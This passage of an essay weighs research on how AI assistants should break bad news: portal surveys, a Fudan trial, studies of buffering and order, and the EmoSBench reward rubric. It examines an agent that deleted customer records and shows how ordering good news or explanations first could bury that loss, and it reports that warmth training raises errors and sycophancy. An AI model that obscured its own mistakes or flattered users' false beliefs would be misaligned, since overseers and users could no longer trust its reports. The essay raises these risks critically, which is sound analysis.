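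Tests on supplied documents don't give a usable error rate either. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the leading model on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, fully passed only 33.2% of the tasks. But the test covers 100 PDFs totaling 4,592 pages, and a response fails if it misses a single criterion. Reading a four-line email from an aunt is far easier. A developer who wants to know how often its product misreports deaths will have to test it on messages about deaths, including ambiguous ones.

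The guessing rate matters more when the user asks about something the document doesn't cover. If the user in case B asks how long people with this cancer usually live, the answer probably won't be in the biopsy report, and a model that guesses could invent a survival figure. The model should take the figure from a source it can name or leave the question for the oncologist.

Human checking can miss errors if a nurse approves an AI's summary without opening the report. For a short message, an assistant can get much of the benefit of human checking by quoting the sentence that contains the news and naming who wrote it, so that the user can check it themselves.

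### People already read the news alone

The main problem with leaving the news to a human is that often no one is available to deliver it. A patient may be choosing between a chatbot and a search engine, whereas advocates of this approach compare the chatbot with a kind doctor at the bedside.

In the United States, the law is partly why patients see test results before speaking to a clinician. Since April 2021, a rule under the 21st Century Cures Act has required immediate electronic access to nearly all test results. Many health systems used to hold back results such as HIV tests, genetic tests for Huntington's disease and biopsies that might show cancer, so that a clinician could review them first. One study found that after the rule took effect, patients viewed four times as many results before speaking to a clinician.

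Most patients seem to prefer seeing test results immediately to waiting for a clinician. Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, surveyed 8,139 patients and carers who used online portals at four American academic medical centres. Of those who answered the question, 95.7% wanted their results as soon as they were available, even if no clinician had reviewed them. Among people whose results were not normal, the figure was 95.3%.

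About 16.5% of people whose results weren't normal said they felt more worried after looking, compared with 5.0% of those with normal results. Explaining the reason for a test beforehand did not clearly reduce worry. The combined odds ratio of 0.70 would mean less worry among patients who had the explanation, but the 99% confidence interval ran from 0.31 to 1.59. This is a little discouraging for the medical view that patients should be prepared before a test, although hearing why a doctor wants a blood test is different from discussing what to do if it shows cancer.

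Only 18.8% of the people who received the survey answered it, and they were mostly white, highly educated and already using the portal, so they were not typical patients. The survey also covered many kinds of tests. Three-quarters of respondents had received blood results, and "not normal" includes slightly raised cholesterol. This may explain why the answers differ so much from those in the skin biopsy study described earlier, in which only about one patient in twenty preferred to get the result through a portal. A patient can also want a result at once and still want a person to explain it.

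A newer, larger survey used patients' records to confirm that they had looked at their results. Suresh, Steitz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results*, analysed answers from 13,898 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. While waiting, 28.0% had felt at least somewhat worried. After looking, only 4.6% felt more anxious than before. Most patients (88.3%) planned to look at future results immediately, including 79.5% of those whose anxiety had risen.

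Abnormal results in general were not clearly associated with increased anxiety, but tests that could diagnose cancer were, with odds about 1.55 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.10). Even that group must include many people whose tests found no cancer. Neither survey separates out the patients who learned from the portal that they were dying, the people advocates of hand-off have most in mind. Suresh and colleagues waited until patients had seen their results to ask how anxious they had been beforehand, so relief or shock may have affected their memories.

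In interviews reported in *Factors Associated With Portal and Telehealth Uptake and Use*, many people said that waiting for a clinician to contact them caused more anxiety than receiving the result, even when the result might be bad. One acknowledged that seeing a result before the doctor could discuss it could be worse in some circumstances.

This evidence is a good reason not to hold results back until a human is free, but it doesn't show that patients can do without one. In the survey by Steitz and colleagues, 12.6% of people who had viewed their results said that nobody ever contacted them to discuss them, and nearly 40% of those who answered a question about further information had searched the internet. People who want a human to deliver the news can fairly reply that hospitals should call more patients. Until hospitals do, the woman with the abnormal Pap test would be better off on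 Friday evening with an accurate assistant than with no one, because it could tell her that most abnormal Pap results don't mean cancer.

### A trial of AI answers before cancer surgery

The portal surveys did not test explanations written by an AI. A trial at the Fudan University Shanghai Cancer Center came closer by testing an AI's answers to real cancer patients. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* describes the results, which the researchers presented in February 2026.

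The patients had newly diagnosed prostate cancer and were about to have the prostate removed. The researchers randomised them by hospital room, 130 to the usual conversation before surgery and 138 to AI-assisted communication. The system collected patients' questions, about 13 per person across the trial, and a language model wrote personalised answers for the AI-assisted group. All patients still talked to a doctor, who did not know which group each patient was in.

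| After the communication | AI-assisted | Usual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient anxiety, median GAD-7 score (0 to 21) | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Doctor's workload, NASA-TLX score (0 to 100) | 37.0 | 54.0 |
| Average length of the conversation | 10.8 minutes | 19.4 minutes |

All three differences were statistically significant (P < 0.001). The anxiety difference is large enough to matter, since a score of 5 is the usual threshold for mild anxiety. Doctors spent less time with each patient in the AI-assisted group, but those patients were more satisfied overall.

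An exploratory analysis suggested that the AI could improve patients' anxiety and mood even without a consultation with a doctor. This result most directly challenges hand-off, but it is the weakest in the trial because exploratory analyses are mainly useful for choosing what to test next. The ASCO Post gives no figures for it.

The trial also tested something easier than breaking bad news. These men already knew they had cancer and were asking about an operation intended to treat it. Answers about catheters and recovery times can calm someone because the truth is often less frightening than what they had imagined, but the truth about a terminal diagnosis may be worse. In their next version, the researchers plan to identify questions the AI should not answer and send them to doctors.

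### Why a bad price is not like a death

Some marketing research, however, suggests that people take disappointing news better from a machine. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023), in *Bad News?*, found that when an offer was worse than customers expected, they were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI agent than from a human. When the offer was better than expected, they responded more favourably to a human.

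Garvey and colleagues explain both results by the intentions people see behind an offer. A customer may suspect a salesperson of greed if the price is high, or credit them with kindness if they give a discount. People attribute weaker intentions to an AI, so they resent it less for a bad offer and thank it less for a good one. They see stronger intentions in a more humanlike AI, so they may be less lenient toward a friendly assistant with a name and a personality than toward a plain automated system.

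Stone, in *Press Release From the Journal of Marketing*, quotes Kim's advice to use an AI to deliver news of unexpectedly high prices, cancellations, rejections and product defects. The researchers also recognised the ethical problem that a company could use AI to get past customers' resistance to poor offers. Duhachek hoped that people who knew about this effect would make better decisions when dealing with AI.

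Findings about price offers are a poor guide to telling someone about a death. The researchers measured whether customers bought and how satisfied they were, but a bereaved person has no offer to accept or refuse. The explanation that an AI helps by removing the suspicion of greed doesn't fit well either, because a user whose aunt writes that their brother has died is unlikely to suspect her of gaining from it.

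The finding about good news may be more relevant to grief than the finding about bad news. People who have lost someone need kindness, and customers gave an AI less credit for kindness than they gave a person. That would support handing the conversation to a person, though Garvey and colleagues did not study condolences.

The finding probably applies better when grave news is also somebody's decision. An insurer that refuses to pay for cancer treatment has a financial interest in the refusal, and the patient may be able to appeal. If hearing it from an AI makes the patient less suspicious, they may accept a decision they should have fought. Similarly, a customer whose records were destroyed by a company's agent may be less angry if an AI tells them, and so ask for less compensation. In these cases the AI can give the news promptly, but it should also name the organisation responsible for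 the decision or loss, and give the patient or customer a way to reach someone who can change the decision or pay for the damage.

### Case A, the message about the brother

Suppose an aunt sent the message about the brother's death in case A. The assistant could summarise it with the other messages, flag it for the user to read, or leave it out and hope that someone phones.

Leaving the death out of the inbox summary is the worst choice. The assistant has no evidence that anyone is about to phone the user, and the aunt may have written because she couldn't get through. A summary that covers the newsletters but omits the death also misrepresents the inbox. The user could spend the day not knowing, then discover that the assistant had read the message that morning.

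Stating the death directly is defensible, and some people would prefer it, especially if they had been expecting the news. But the user may be at work or on a train, and a summary gives them no chance to choose where they hear it. The summary could also name the wrong person. If an uncle writes "my brother died last night", the dead man could be the user's father.

I would have the assistant flag the message, separately from the rest of the summary:

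> Your aunt sent you a message at 7:40 this morning with serious family news. I suggest reading it or calling her before you look at anything else. I can also tell you what it says. The other messages look routine.

The user will probably open the email within seconds, so the flag doesn't spare them much. But they get the news in the words of someone who knew their brother and can answer the phone, which is as close to a hand-off as the assistant can get. The flag also passes the test for an invitation that doesn't withhold the news, because the user knows there is news and only has to ask.

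If they do ask, the assistant should answer at once, without asking whether they are sure: "She writes that your brother died last night. I'm so sorry. She'd like you to call her." "She writes" makes clear where the information came from, which matters if the message turns out to be mistaken or a scam. If the user ignores the flag and asks about another email, the assistant should answer and then mention the aunt's message once more. It should leave her email marked as unread so that it doesn't get lost among the old ones.

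An assistant that reads messages aloud in a car has a reason to delay grave news until the driver has parked. It can mention that a family message is waiting to be read then, and share the contents earlier only if the driver insists.

The harder version happens at three in the morning, when the user has read the message and the aunt's phone is off. Many hand-offs at this point amount to a suggestion to reach out to loved ones, which is little use to someone who has just lost one and can't wake the others. A better reply would be:

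> Your aunt may be asleep. Her message doesn't say how he died, so she's probably the person to ask. I can help you write a text asking her to ring as soon as she wakes up. Is anyone with you, or is there a friend or neighbour you'd feel able to wake? Are you safe where you are? I'm an AI, so I can't come over, but you can keep writing to me until you reach someone.

The reply names a particular person and tells the user how to contact her. It states what the message leaves out, so the user doesn't have to search it again for a cause of death. It suggests someone else for the hours before the aunt wakes, and doesn't promise that she will ring back. The assistant can't see the user, and the question about safety partly makes up for that. If the user's answer suggests that they might hurt themselves, the assistant should ask about that directly, give the number of a local crisis line and tell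 them to call emergency services if the danger is immediate.

The assistant should not contact other relatives on its own initiative, even to find someone who is awake. The aunt didn't say who else knows, and a text to the user's mother asking her to call about the death might be how she learns that her son has died.

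## Whether the bad news should come first

The assistant in case A warns of "serious family news" before the user reads about the death, while the agent in case C opens with the deletion. Advice on softening bad news rarely helps in choosing between these approaches, because it tends to mix up four different openings. The table shows each opening before the same sentence, "The cancer has come back."

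| Opening | Example | What the patient knows before the news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning shot | "I'm afraid I have bad news." | That something is wrong |
| Buffer | "Thank you for coming in last week. We know how hard it is to wait for results." | Nothing new |
| Explanation first | "Your blood test in March was high, so we ordered a scan and compared it with last year's." | Why there was a scan, and perhaps enough to guess the rest |
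| Good news first | "Your heart and lungs look healthy." | Something true that may raise their hopes |

Researchers have tested all four, mostly with credit refusals, job rejections and personality feedback. When the news was a fatal illness, participants usually had to imagine receiving it.

### One sentence of warning

SPIKES puts the warning shot at the start of its Knowledge step, and the sociologist Douglas Maynard calls the same strategy "forecasting" in *How to tell patients bad news* (1997). Porensky and Carpenter (2016), in *Breaking bad news: Effects of forecasting diagnosis and framing prognosis*, tested whether it helps. They asked 128 people to imagine a consultation in which a doctor on video told them they had cancer and discussed the outlook. Those who heard a warning first were no less distressed than those who did not, and they remembered no more of what the doctor said.

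The wording of the prognosis made more difference. Positive wording left people less distressed and more hopeful, but they remembered some of the statistics less well.

The experiment is weak evidence against warning shots. A study of this size could miss a small benefit, and Undark (2019) objects to this kind of research because healthy volunteers probably don't want the same things as patients. A warning also gives a person time to sit down or reach for someone's hand, which doesn't help a volunteer who knows the cancer isn't real. Still, doctors recommend warning shots from experience, and the experiment adds no support for that recommendation.

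In 2017, the linguist Alan Manning and the English professor Nicole Amare asked the broader question of how much lead-in people want at all. They gave 145 participants two versions of each piece of bad news and asked them to rate how clear, considerate, honest and direct each version was, among other qualities. According to Quartz's *The best thing to do when giving bad news*, the news ranged from a defective airbag to test results suggesting cancer, and participants preferred the direct version to a long preamble every time.

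How directly people wanted bad news delivered depended on the subject. For news about a relationship, such as a break-up or a dismissal, they liked a very short opening. Manning's example in Christensen (2017), *Delivering bad news?*, is "we need to talk", which gives the listener a couple of seconds to prepare. For physical facts, such as toxic water or a cancer diagnosis, they wanted no lead-in. Jackson (2017), in *The Good Way to Deliver Bad News*, adds that people accepted longer buffers only when the news challenged their beliefs or sense of who they were.

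A brother's death is hard to place in this scheme because it is a physical fact that also ends a relationship. Several of the physical examples are also dangers people can escape. Manning says that someone whose house is on fire just wants to know and get out, so urgency may explain part of the preference for bluntness. Case C is the easiest of the three to settle because the deletion of records is both physical and urgent.

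Two studies outside the United States suggest instead that grave news should not come first. In *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, a study in an Islamic cultural context, most participants wanted the speaker to begin with "Allah's will" and then introduce the disease in a structured way. Very few wanted to hear the diagnosis with no introduction. Patients interviewed for *Patients' preferences for delivering bad news in palliative care in Ethiopia* also preferred to be told gradually and in a friendly way, although they wanted to know about their illness in detail.

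Neither study compared how people fared after gradual and direct disclosure. But the Ethiopian interviewees were seriously ill, so their views are more relevant to case B than those of people imagining a faulty airbag. They were also describing a conversation with someone in the room, and 89% of participants in the cancer study preferred to hear such news face to face. A gradual approach works in person because the doctor stays until the end.

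### Buffers in letters of refusal

Textbooks on business writing long taught that a refusal should open with a neutral or pleasant "buffer" sentence. Kitty Locker of Ohio State University tested this advice in two experiments, described in the university's *Up-Front Rejection The Best Policy For Most Refusal Letters* (1999). In one, 886 students read a letter from a furniture store denying them credit. In the other, 663 students read a rejection from a graduate school. Some letters opened with a buffer and others with the refusal.

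The buffers did not help, and Locker thought they might annoy many readers, who can usually see through them. Surprise mattered more, and in both experiments the students who said they were surprised reacted worst. Locker also varied the graduate applicants' other options, telling half that three other schools had admitted them and the other half that five of their six schools had turned them down. Rejection hurt most when readers had few other options and had expected to get in.

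Surprise may help explain why a warning might work where a buffer doesn't. A buffer leaves the reader's expectations unchanged or even raises them, while a warning shot lowers them slightly before the news arrives. However, Locker did not control how surprised people were, and those who felt most hurt may have remembered being more surprised than they had been.

Limaye's *Buffers in Bad News Messages and Recipient Perceptions* also found that the position of a rejection in the message made little difference to how recipients saw themselves or the sender. Offering an alternative or a solution did more for goodwill.

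Most of these readers were not refused anything in real life, but an older study used genuine rejections. In *Characteristics of Rejection Letters and Their Effects on Job Applicants*, Jablin and Krone (1984) surveyed 179 students about their most recent rejection letter after a first interview, and 170 sent in the letter. Few features of the letters affected how the applicants felt about themselves. The result is little help in judging order, because 86% of the letters put the rejection in the second paragraph. The study also compared "direct" with "indirect" letters, but these terms referred to wording, such as "we have no position for you" versus "we cannot encourage you at this time". The loss was also modest, since the typical applicant had already had seven such interviews.

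### Explaining before telling

The best evidence for delaying bad news comes from *Effects of Directness in Bad-News E-Mails and Voice Mails* (Jansen and Janssen, 2013), which tested emails and voicemails that gave the explanation either before or after the news. People valued the messages more highly when the explanation came first, but only in emails.

More than 1,100 people aged 15 to 77 took part in Jansen and Janssen's study, according to strategy+business' *Bad News Is Worse through Email*. They read or heard that an iPod was beyond repair, a holiday was cancelled, a medical test needed repeating or a promotion had gone to someone else. Jansen and Janssen left out deaths and dismissals because they thought no one would realistically send such news by email or voicemail. That assumption is less safe now that software summarises inboxes automatically.

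The experiment also found that readers were much less inclined to agree with the company when its email opened with the bad news. Putting the explanation first gives readers the company's reasons before they have anything to object to, which is useful if the reasons are good and the readers have nothing urgent to do. When an agent reports its own error, this order would work in the agent's favour. Opening with "The table had no recent activity and its name suggested a test copy" makes the deletion sound reasonable before the employee knows that anything is missing.

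Explanations can cause a milder version of this problem in case B. A pathology report may describe the sample and how the laboratory examined it before it gives a diagnosis. If a chatbot explains the report in that order, the user has to read several paragraphs about tissue before learning the diagnosis.

### Good news first

People who have both good and bad news to give tend to prefer a different order from the people receiving it. The psychologists Angela Legg and Kate Sweeny published three experiments on this in 2014.

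In the first, 121 college students worked in pairs. Science News' *Do you want the good news or the bad news first?* reports that they took a personality test and were then told the results were partly good and partly bad. Of the students due to receive results, 78% wanted the bad news first. Of those due to give them, 54% preferred to start with the good news, which Legg writes was mostly because of their own discomfort.

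In the second experiment, people delivered the results. Without instructions, 68% led with the good news. When the researchers asked them to imagine being the recipient, or to protect the recipient's feelings, most led with the bad news. Legg and Sweeny also criticise the "bad news sandwich", which puts bad news between two pieces of good news. According to Miller's account, they conclude that it mainly benefits the giver, because the recipient spends the opening anxiously waiting for the rest.

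In the third experiment, the researchers chose the order at random and tracked people's mood and worry. Those who heard the bad news first felt better after the good news and ended less worried than the other group. But they were less willing to act on the bad news. Fewer than half of them chose to watch a video on improving their personality instead of stapling papers, compared with about two-thirds of those who heard the bad news last.

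Legg therefore advises putting bad news first when nothing can be done, and last when the recipient should act. If the agent in case C followed this advice literally, it would start with the successful part of the cleanup and finish with the lost records, so that the employee would be worried enough to respond.

I think that would be a mistake. Everyone in the experiment heard both the good news and the bad, but an employee may not finish the message. A student who scores badly for selfishness may need a little worry to sit through a video, but someone who has just lost the firm's customer records doesn't need it to act. The group that heard the bad news first also seems to have relaxed because good news followed, and the agent can avoid that by reporting the loss and then the decision the employee has to make. Legg similarly advises doctors to follow bad news with what the patient can do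 to get better.

When the news is a death, there is usually no good news to put before or after it. An assistant that looked for some, for example by mentioning that the other messages were routine, would be doing what the uneasy students did.

### A benchmark that penalises directness

A person who pads bad news delays an awkward moment by a few seconds. A model presumably has no such reason to delay, so if it pads the news, it probably learned the habit in training. *EmoS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that could teach this habit.

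Wang and colleagues' benchmark, EmoSBench, contains about 4,000 recorded dialogues. It tests how well a model judges the emotional intelligence of spoken replies, which the model scores from 1 to 4. Wang and colleagues also trained their own judge, EmoS, and hope to use it as a reward model, a program whose scores guide the training of other models.

One of the ten tasks is "Proactive Mitigation and Emotional Buffering". To produce examples, the team prompted a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to write a user's remark and four replies of different quality. The prompt requires good replies to include "clear prior buffering rather than stating the negative outcome directly". The lowest score goes to a reply that "states negative facts bluntly".

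In the prompt's example, an angry caller says a parcel has been stuck at a distribution centre for three days and must arrive by tomorrow. The best reply apologises for the worry, sympathises about the gift, blames heavy rain and promises priority delivery in the morning. The worst says in a cold voice that delays are normal and tells the caller to stop chasing.

This example can't show that buffering helps. The caller already knows the parcel is late, and the best reply brings good news. The worst reply is rude as well as direct, and it offers no help. The example doesn't include a kind reply that opens with the outcome, such as "Your parcel won't arrive tomorrow, and I'm sorry. I can refund it now so that you can buy something locally."

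Training would strongly push EmoS to copy the labels exactly. The accuracy part of its training reward is 2e^(−2d), where d is the gap between its score and the label, and is zero when the gap is 3. This reward is 2 for an exact match and about 0.27 for a gap of one. If the training data labelled a kind but direct reply 1 and EmoS gave it 3, the accuracy reward would be only about 0.04.

A speaking model trained on these scores would learn to say something sympathetic before reporting any bad outcome, and the scoring rule doesn't limit how long the sympathy can last. The training prompt asks for delays and refusals, but the model could carry the habit over to a biopsy result, where "I completely understand how anxious you must be" only prolongs the wait. It might also learn good habits, because the rule also rewards a suitable tone and a practical next step.

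The evidence for offering a next step is much stronger than the evidence for opening with a buffer. Limaye found that offering alternatives promotes goodwill, while Locker found no benefit from buffers. Jansen and Janssen found that people preferred to hear an explanation first, but not in voicemails, which are the closer parallel to a speaking model. A single "I'm sorry" before the news would probably do no harm and might count as buffering under the rule, but rewarding buffers for their own sake is risky.

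On this task, EmoS matched the labels 93% of the time and graduate students 90%. These figures show that people and models can apply the rule consistently. To find out whether the rule is right, researchers would have to give people real bad news in both forms and ask them afterwards.

A related task in EmoSBench requires replies to address emotion before offering solutions, even when someone has lost data. In its example, a caller's bid documents have vanished an hour before the deadline. The top-scoring reply admits the mistake, asks the caller to calm down and describes the recovery work before telling them, after 29 words, that they can resubmit the file now.

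### Acknowledgement before advice

Developers understandably want sympathy to come early, since people often dislike advice from someone who hasn't taken in their problem. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, collected 695 conversations between 109 information workers and language models, and had the workers rate the empathy of each reply. The workers particularly valued replies that showed an understanding of their point of view and fitted their situation, and a single poor reply substantially lowered their rating of the whole conversation.

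Suh and colleagues treat knowing when to listen, validate or advise as part of an appropriate response, which is a reasonable basis for acknowledging a problem before suggesting how to fix it. When someone tells a chatbot that their project has been cancelled, an opening sentence of sympathy delays only the advice, because they already know the bad news. But the same opening would make no sense to the employee in case C, who doesn't yet know about the deletion.

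When an AI breaks the news itself, acknowledgement should therefore come after the news. In case B, the assistant gives the main finding, responds to the user's disbelief and discusses appointments only later. In case C, the assistant has to give advice sooner because other systems may be overwriting the records.

### What the first twenty words tell the reader

In most of these experiments, people judged a whole message. Outside the laboratory, people skim, and a phone notification may show only the subject and the first line, so they may see only the opening for some time.

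This changes the effect of a warning shot. When someone says "I'm afraid I have bad news" aloud, the listener waits a couple of seconds for the rest. On a locked phone, the same words can leave the reader frightened through a two-hour meeting, without enough information to act. A notification should therefore include who or what the news concerns and what to do. The flag in case A names the aunt and suggests a call.

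The cost of a buffer is also higher on a screen. Here is a shortened report for case C, with the loss first:

> I deleted your customer records by mistake. Could you decide now whether to stop other systems? They may overwrite the data. The newest backup is three months old. The cleanup removed 214 duplicate entries and freed 30 gigabytes of storage.

The same four sentences can also start with the good news:

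> The cleanup removed 214 duplicate entries and freed 30 gigabytes of storage. The newest backup is from three months ago. I deleted your customer records by mistake. Please decide now whether to stop other systems, which may overwrite the data.

Someone who stops after twenty words of the first version knows what is gone, who deleted it and what they have to decide. After twenty words of the second, they know only that the job went well and that somebody should probably make a new backup. Although every sentence in the second version is true, the employee could read it and still go to lunch while new data overwrote the old. The storage figures could wait for another message, since good news at the end may make the loss seem less urgent.

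People seem to soften bad news less when they write it on a computer than when they say it aloud. INFORMS's *Delivering Bad News by E-Mail Is More Accurate, Less Painful, Study Suggests* (1999) reports this difference in an experiment where 117 undergraduates passed on good or bad information to fellow students. A model trained to buffer bad news would lose this advantage of writing.

A long agent log can bury a loss even when the wording isn't softened. Agents can carry out dozens of steps, and the simplest report lists them in the order they happened. If the deletion was step 17 of 40, it will appear between a renamed column and a rebuilt index, and the list may well end with a message that the job finished successfully. The employee would have to read through the list to find the deletion, and would have no reason to look for it.

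The Model Spec's advice to put key points first would prevent this if the agent ranked its actions by consequence. Actions it may be unable to undo would go at the top, then anything that needs a decision, then the full log. Ranking is less reliable when a second model condenses the report before a human sees it, because "deleted customer records" can become "removed unused data". For a loss as serious as the one in case C, the agent should send the employee a separate message with the deletion in the subject line.

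## Whether a warm tone helps, and what happens when tone and content clash

An assistant can state a death plainly in the first line and still get the message badly wrong: "Busy morning! Your brother has died, and you have two newsletters and a dentist reminder." This is a tone mismatch, where a message's emotional tone does not fit its content. Several real products have produced one, or something close to it, for different reasons.

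### Products that misjudged the moment

In October 2024 a software developer in New York found out from his phone that his girlfriend had left him. Apple's automatic summary of her texts read "No longer in a relationship; wants belongings from the apartment." The feature writes every summary in the same clipped fragments, which work well for a parcel delivery. This summary was accurate, but it left out anything she had written to explain herself or be kind.

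Two months later the same feature showed a false headline under the BBC's name that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione, accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, was alive and in custody. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended summaries for news apps. The error came from condensing the news, and because the tone was right for a news alert, readers had no warning to doubt it.

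In October 2023, Microsoft's news service republished a Guardian article about a young woman found dead at a school in Sydney. The service placed an automatically generated poll next to the article, inviting readers to guess whether she had died by murder, accident or suicide. Microsoft's mistake was not checking how serious the subject was. Some readers blamed the Guardian's journalist, who had nothing to do with the poll. Microsoft then switched off its generated polls on all news articles.

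In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College sent an email urging students to look after one another. The wording was suitably sombre, but a line at the bottom credited ChatGPT with the text. Students were angry, and the office apologised. The senders had failed to consider whether the occasion called for their own words. Better writing by the model would not have helped, which supports the case for leaving some messages to a human.

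Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, got both the facts and the tone wrong in September 2025, after a gunman shot the activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. A user asked whether Kirk could survive, and Grok replied that Kirk "takes the roast in stride with a laugh" and would survive easily. Kirk died of his wounds. Grok lacked information about his condition and answered with its usual banter. Even without that information, a sober reply would have said that early reports were unclear, and it would not have read as a joke about a killing.

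Extra warmth might have helped in the first case. In the others, the product needed a correct fact, a person's own words, or a way to recognise that someone had died.

### Where a default tone comes from

Developers shape a model's usual manner by showing it example replies in the voice they want, then training it on people's choices between pairs of replies. Most of those choices concern ordinary requests, such as a recipe or a broken formula, where a cheerful opening does little harm and people may prefer it. Messages about deaths are rare, so they do little to correct the habit of opening cheerfully.

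Training on people's choices can also teach models bad habits. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Sharma and colleagues on five older models, in which replies that matched a user's stated view often earned higher ratings. Training on those ratings could then make models somewhat less truthful. Wu and colleagues list "canned empathy" among the resulting habits, which is generic reassurance that a model repeats across very different disclosures. They found few comparable measurements for the newest models, so nobody can say how common canned empathy is now.

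Companies also adjust the personality directly, sometimes with a hidden instruction that accompanies every conversation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show how often this happens. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. On 10 February it made the model's replies "more measured and grounded in tone". In March it reduced teaser phrases in GPT-5.3 Instant, giving "You'll never believe…" as an example. Such a phrase would be appalling just before a biopsy result, even though it is only a small annoyance in a chat about films.

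Users can also choose a tone themselves. According to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025), a November 2025 update to ChatGPT added tones including "Friendly", "Candid" and "Quirky". Someone who picks "Quirky" while planning a party has not asked to hear about a death in that tone six months later.

These layers explain why a system can use the same cheerful style for very different content. In case A, the user makes a routine request for an inbox summary in an ordinary tone. Only the aunt's email shows that the news is grave, so a system that takes its tone from the request will miss it.

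In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) analysed 672 of the conversations with AI assistants that Suh and colleagues had collected, in which participants had said beforehand how much empathy they wanted. People wanted much more empathy in distressing situations than when learning a skill, but assistants tended to offer about the same amount in every situation. Shayegani and colleagues then trained small add-ons to a model, each for a different group of tasks. By their own automated measures, this closed about 73% of the gap between the empathy people wanted and what they got.

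They also found that written instructions about empathy lost much of their effect as a conversation went on. If a developer relies on one line telling the model to be sensitive, that line may work for the first reply to a bereaved user but have much less effect by the twentieth.

In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested mainstream chatbots with simulated users who grew steadily more upset and hostile over the course of a chat. The chatbots generally stayed safe and polite, but their replies became shallow, repetitive or moralising, and these failures became more likely as the emotion rose. The simulated users were defending bad behaviour, so they are a poor model of a grieving person. The results are still a reason to test tone throughout a conversation after grave news, because testing only the first reply would miss this kind of decline.

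### Warm, but without sugar-coating

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec has separate rules on warmth and optimism. In the rule on warmth, OpenAI wants models to show kindness, gentle wit and "frank, genuine friendliness" without being saccharine or using the language of therapy. It hopes users will leave "energized, inspired, and maybe even smiling". That would be the wrong aim for a message about a brother's death, but the humour is supposed to suit the context.

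OpenAI's rule on optimism is stricter. A model should be generally hopeful, but it "doesn't sugar-coat things or overly soften its responses". In one example, a user who has been drawing for a while says they are still bad at faces. OpenAI rejects the reply "I bet you're better than you think" as overly optimistic and therefore unhelpful. In the reply it approves, the model agrees that faces are hard and suggests practising one feature at a time. The same reasoning applies, with far more at stake, when a patient hopes a tumour is a cyst.

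The two rules also differ in how easily they can be overridden. Warmth is a "guideline", which context alone can override, so an email reporting a death should be enough to make the model drop its playfulness. The rule against sugar-coating is a user-level rule, which only an explicit instruction can override. When grave news arrives, the model should therefore stop joking but remain frank. This is sensible, but neither rule helps unless the model notices the news.

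OpenAI's example of a user whose father died last year is less useful for breaking bad news. The user says their friends seem tired of hearing about him. The approved reply says that grief often lasts longer than people expect, and suggests a support group, a therapist, a journal, or planting a tree in his memory. Some of that may be welcome after a year, but in the first hour it would seem generic and impersonal. The rejected reply tells the user either to keep dwelling on the death or to move on, which would be cruel at any time.

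### The evidence that warmth helps

People who rate written medical replies tend to find AI more empathetic than doctors. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review by Richter, Buszello and colleagues, includes ten studies that compared language models with doctors or standard materials. Six compared replies directly, and the models scored significantly higher on empathy in five. In one large study, raters judged 45.1% of chatbot replies and 4.6% of doctors' replies empathetic.

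Richter and colleagues were able to combine four of the studies, with a total of 2,604 evaluations. The models had a large advantage of 1.02 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.44 to 1.60). Results also varied considerably between studies, and most of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance (I² = 73%).

None of the ten studies was a randomised trial, and none measured long-term trust. The models also wrote longer replies. A doctor clearing messages at the end of a shift may write only two lines, and a rater may mark the reply down partly for its length. The comparison shows that a model can easily sound kinder in writing than a busy doctor. It can't show how either would do with a frightened patient, and most trials of communication training have the same limitation.

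One result in the review, on clarity, bears more directly on case B. When GPT-4 rewrote pathology reports in simpler language, patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10, and consultations took 70% less time. A patient might well prefer a clearer report to more expressions of sympathy.

Ratings can also mislead because people may prefer an assistant whose advice doesn't help them. Wu and colleagues describe experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, with 2,405 participants. People who received validating advice about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more. Shayegani and colleagues found that perceived empathy correlated with satisfaction, at 0.64. A developer who tunes a product for satisfaction will therefore tend to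 make it warmer, whether or not the warmth helps people.

### What warmth can cost

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warmer manner changes what a model tells people. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping their meaning. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models of different sizes, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on the rewritten replies.

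Each original model and its warm version answered the same 500 questions from each of three tests of general and medical knowledge, and the same 125 questions about conspiracy theories and disinformation. The warm versions' error rates were higher on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The researchers also modified some questions by adding a sentence in which the user expressed an emotion, an attitude to the model or a mistaken belief.

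| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average on any of the four tests, so the averages are safer to quote. Anger and happiness made no significant difference to the gap.

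*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's web summary of the paper, gives an example. Most models say it's a hoax when asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A warm model began by calling coughing "an interesting response" and then treated the idea as plausible.

The bottom rows of the table are worryingly similar to case B. A user who writes "I'm so scared, but I think it's just a cyst" is expressing both fear and a mistaken belief. Together, these give a model that has learned to keep people comfortable enough cues to agree with the belief.

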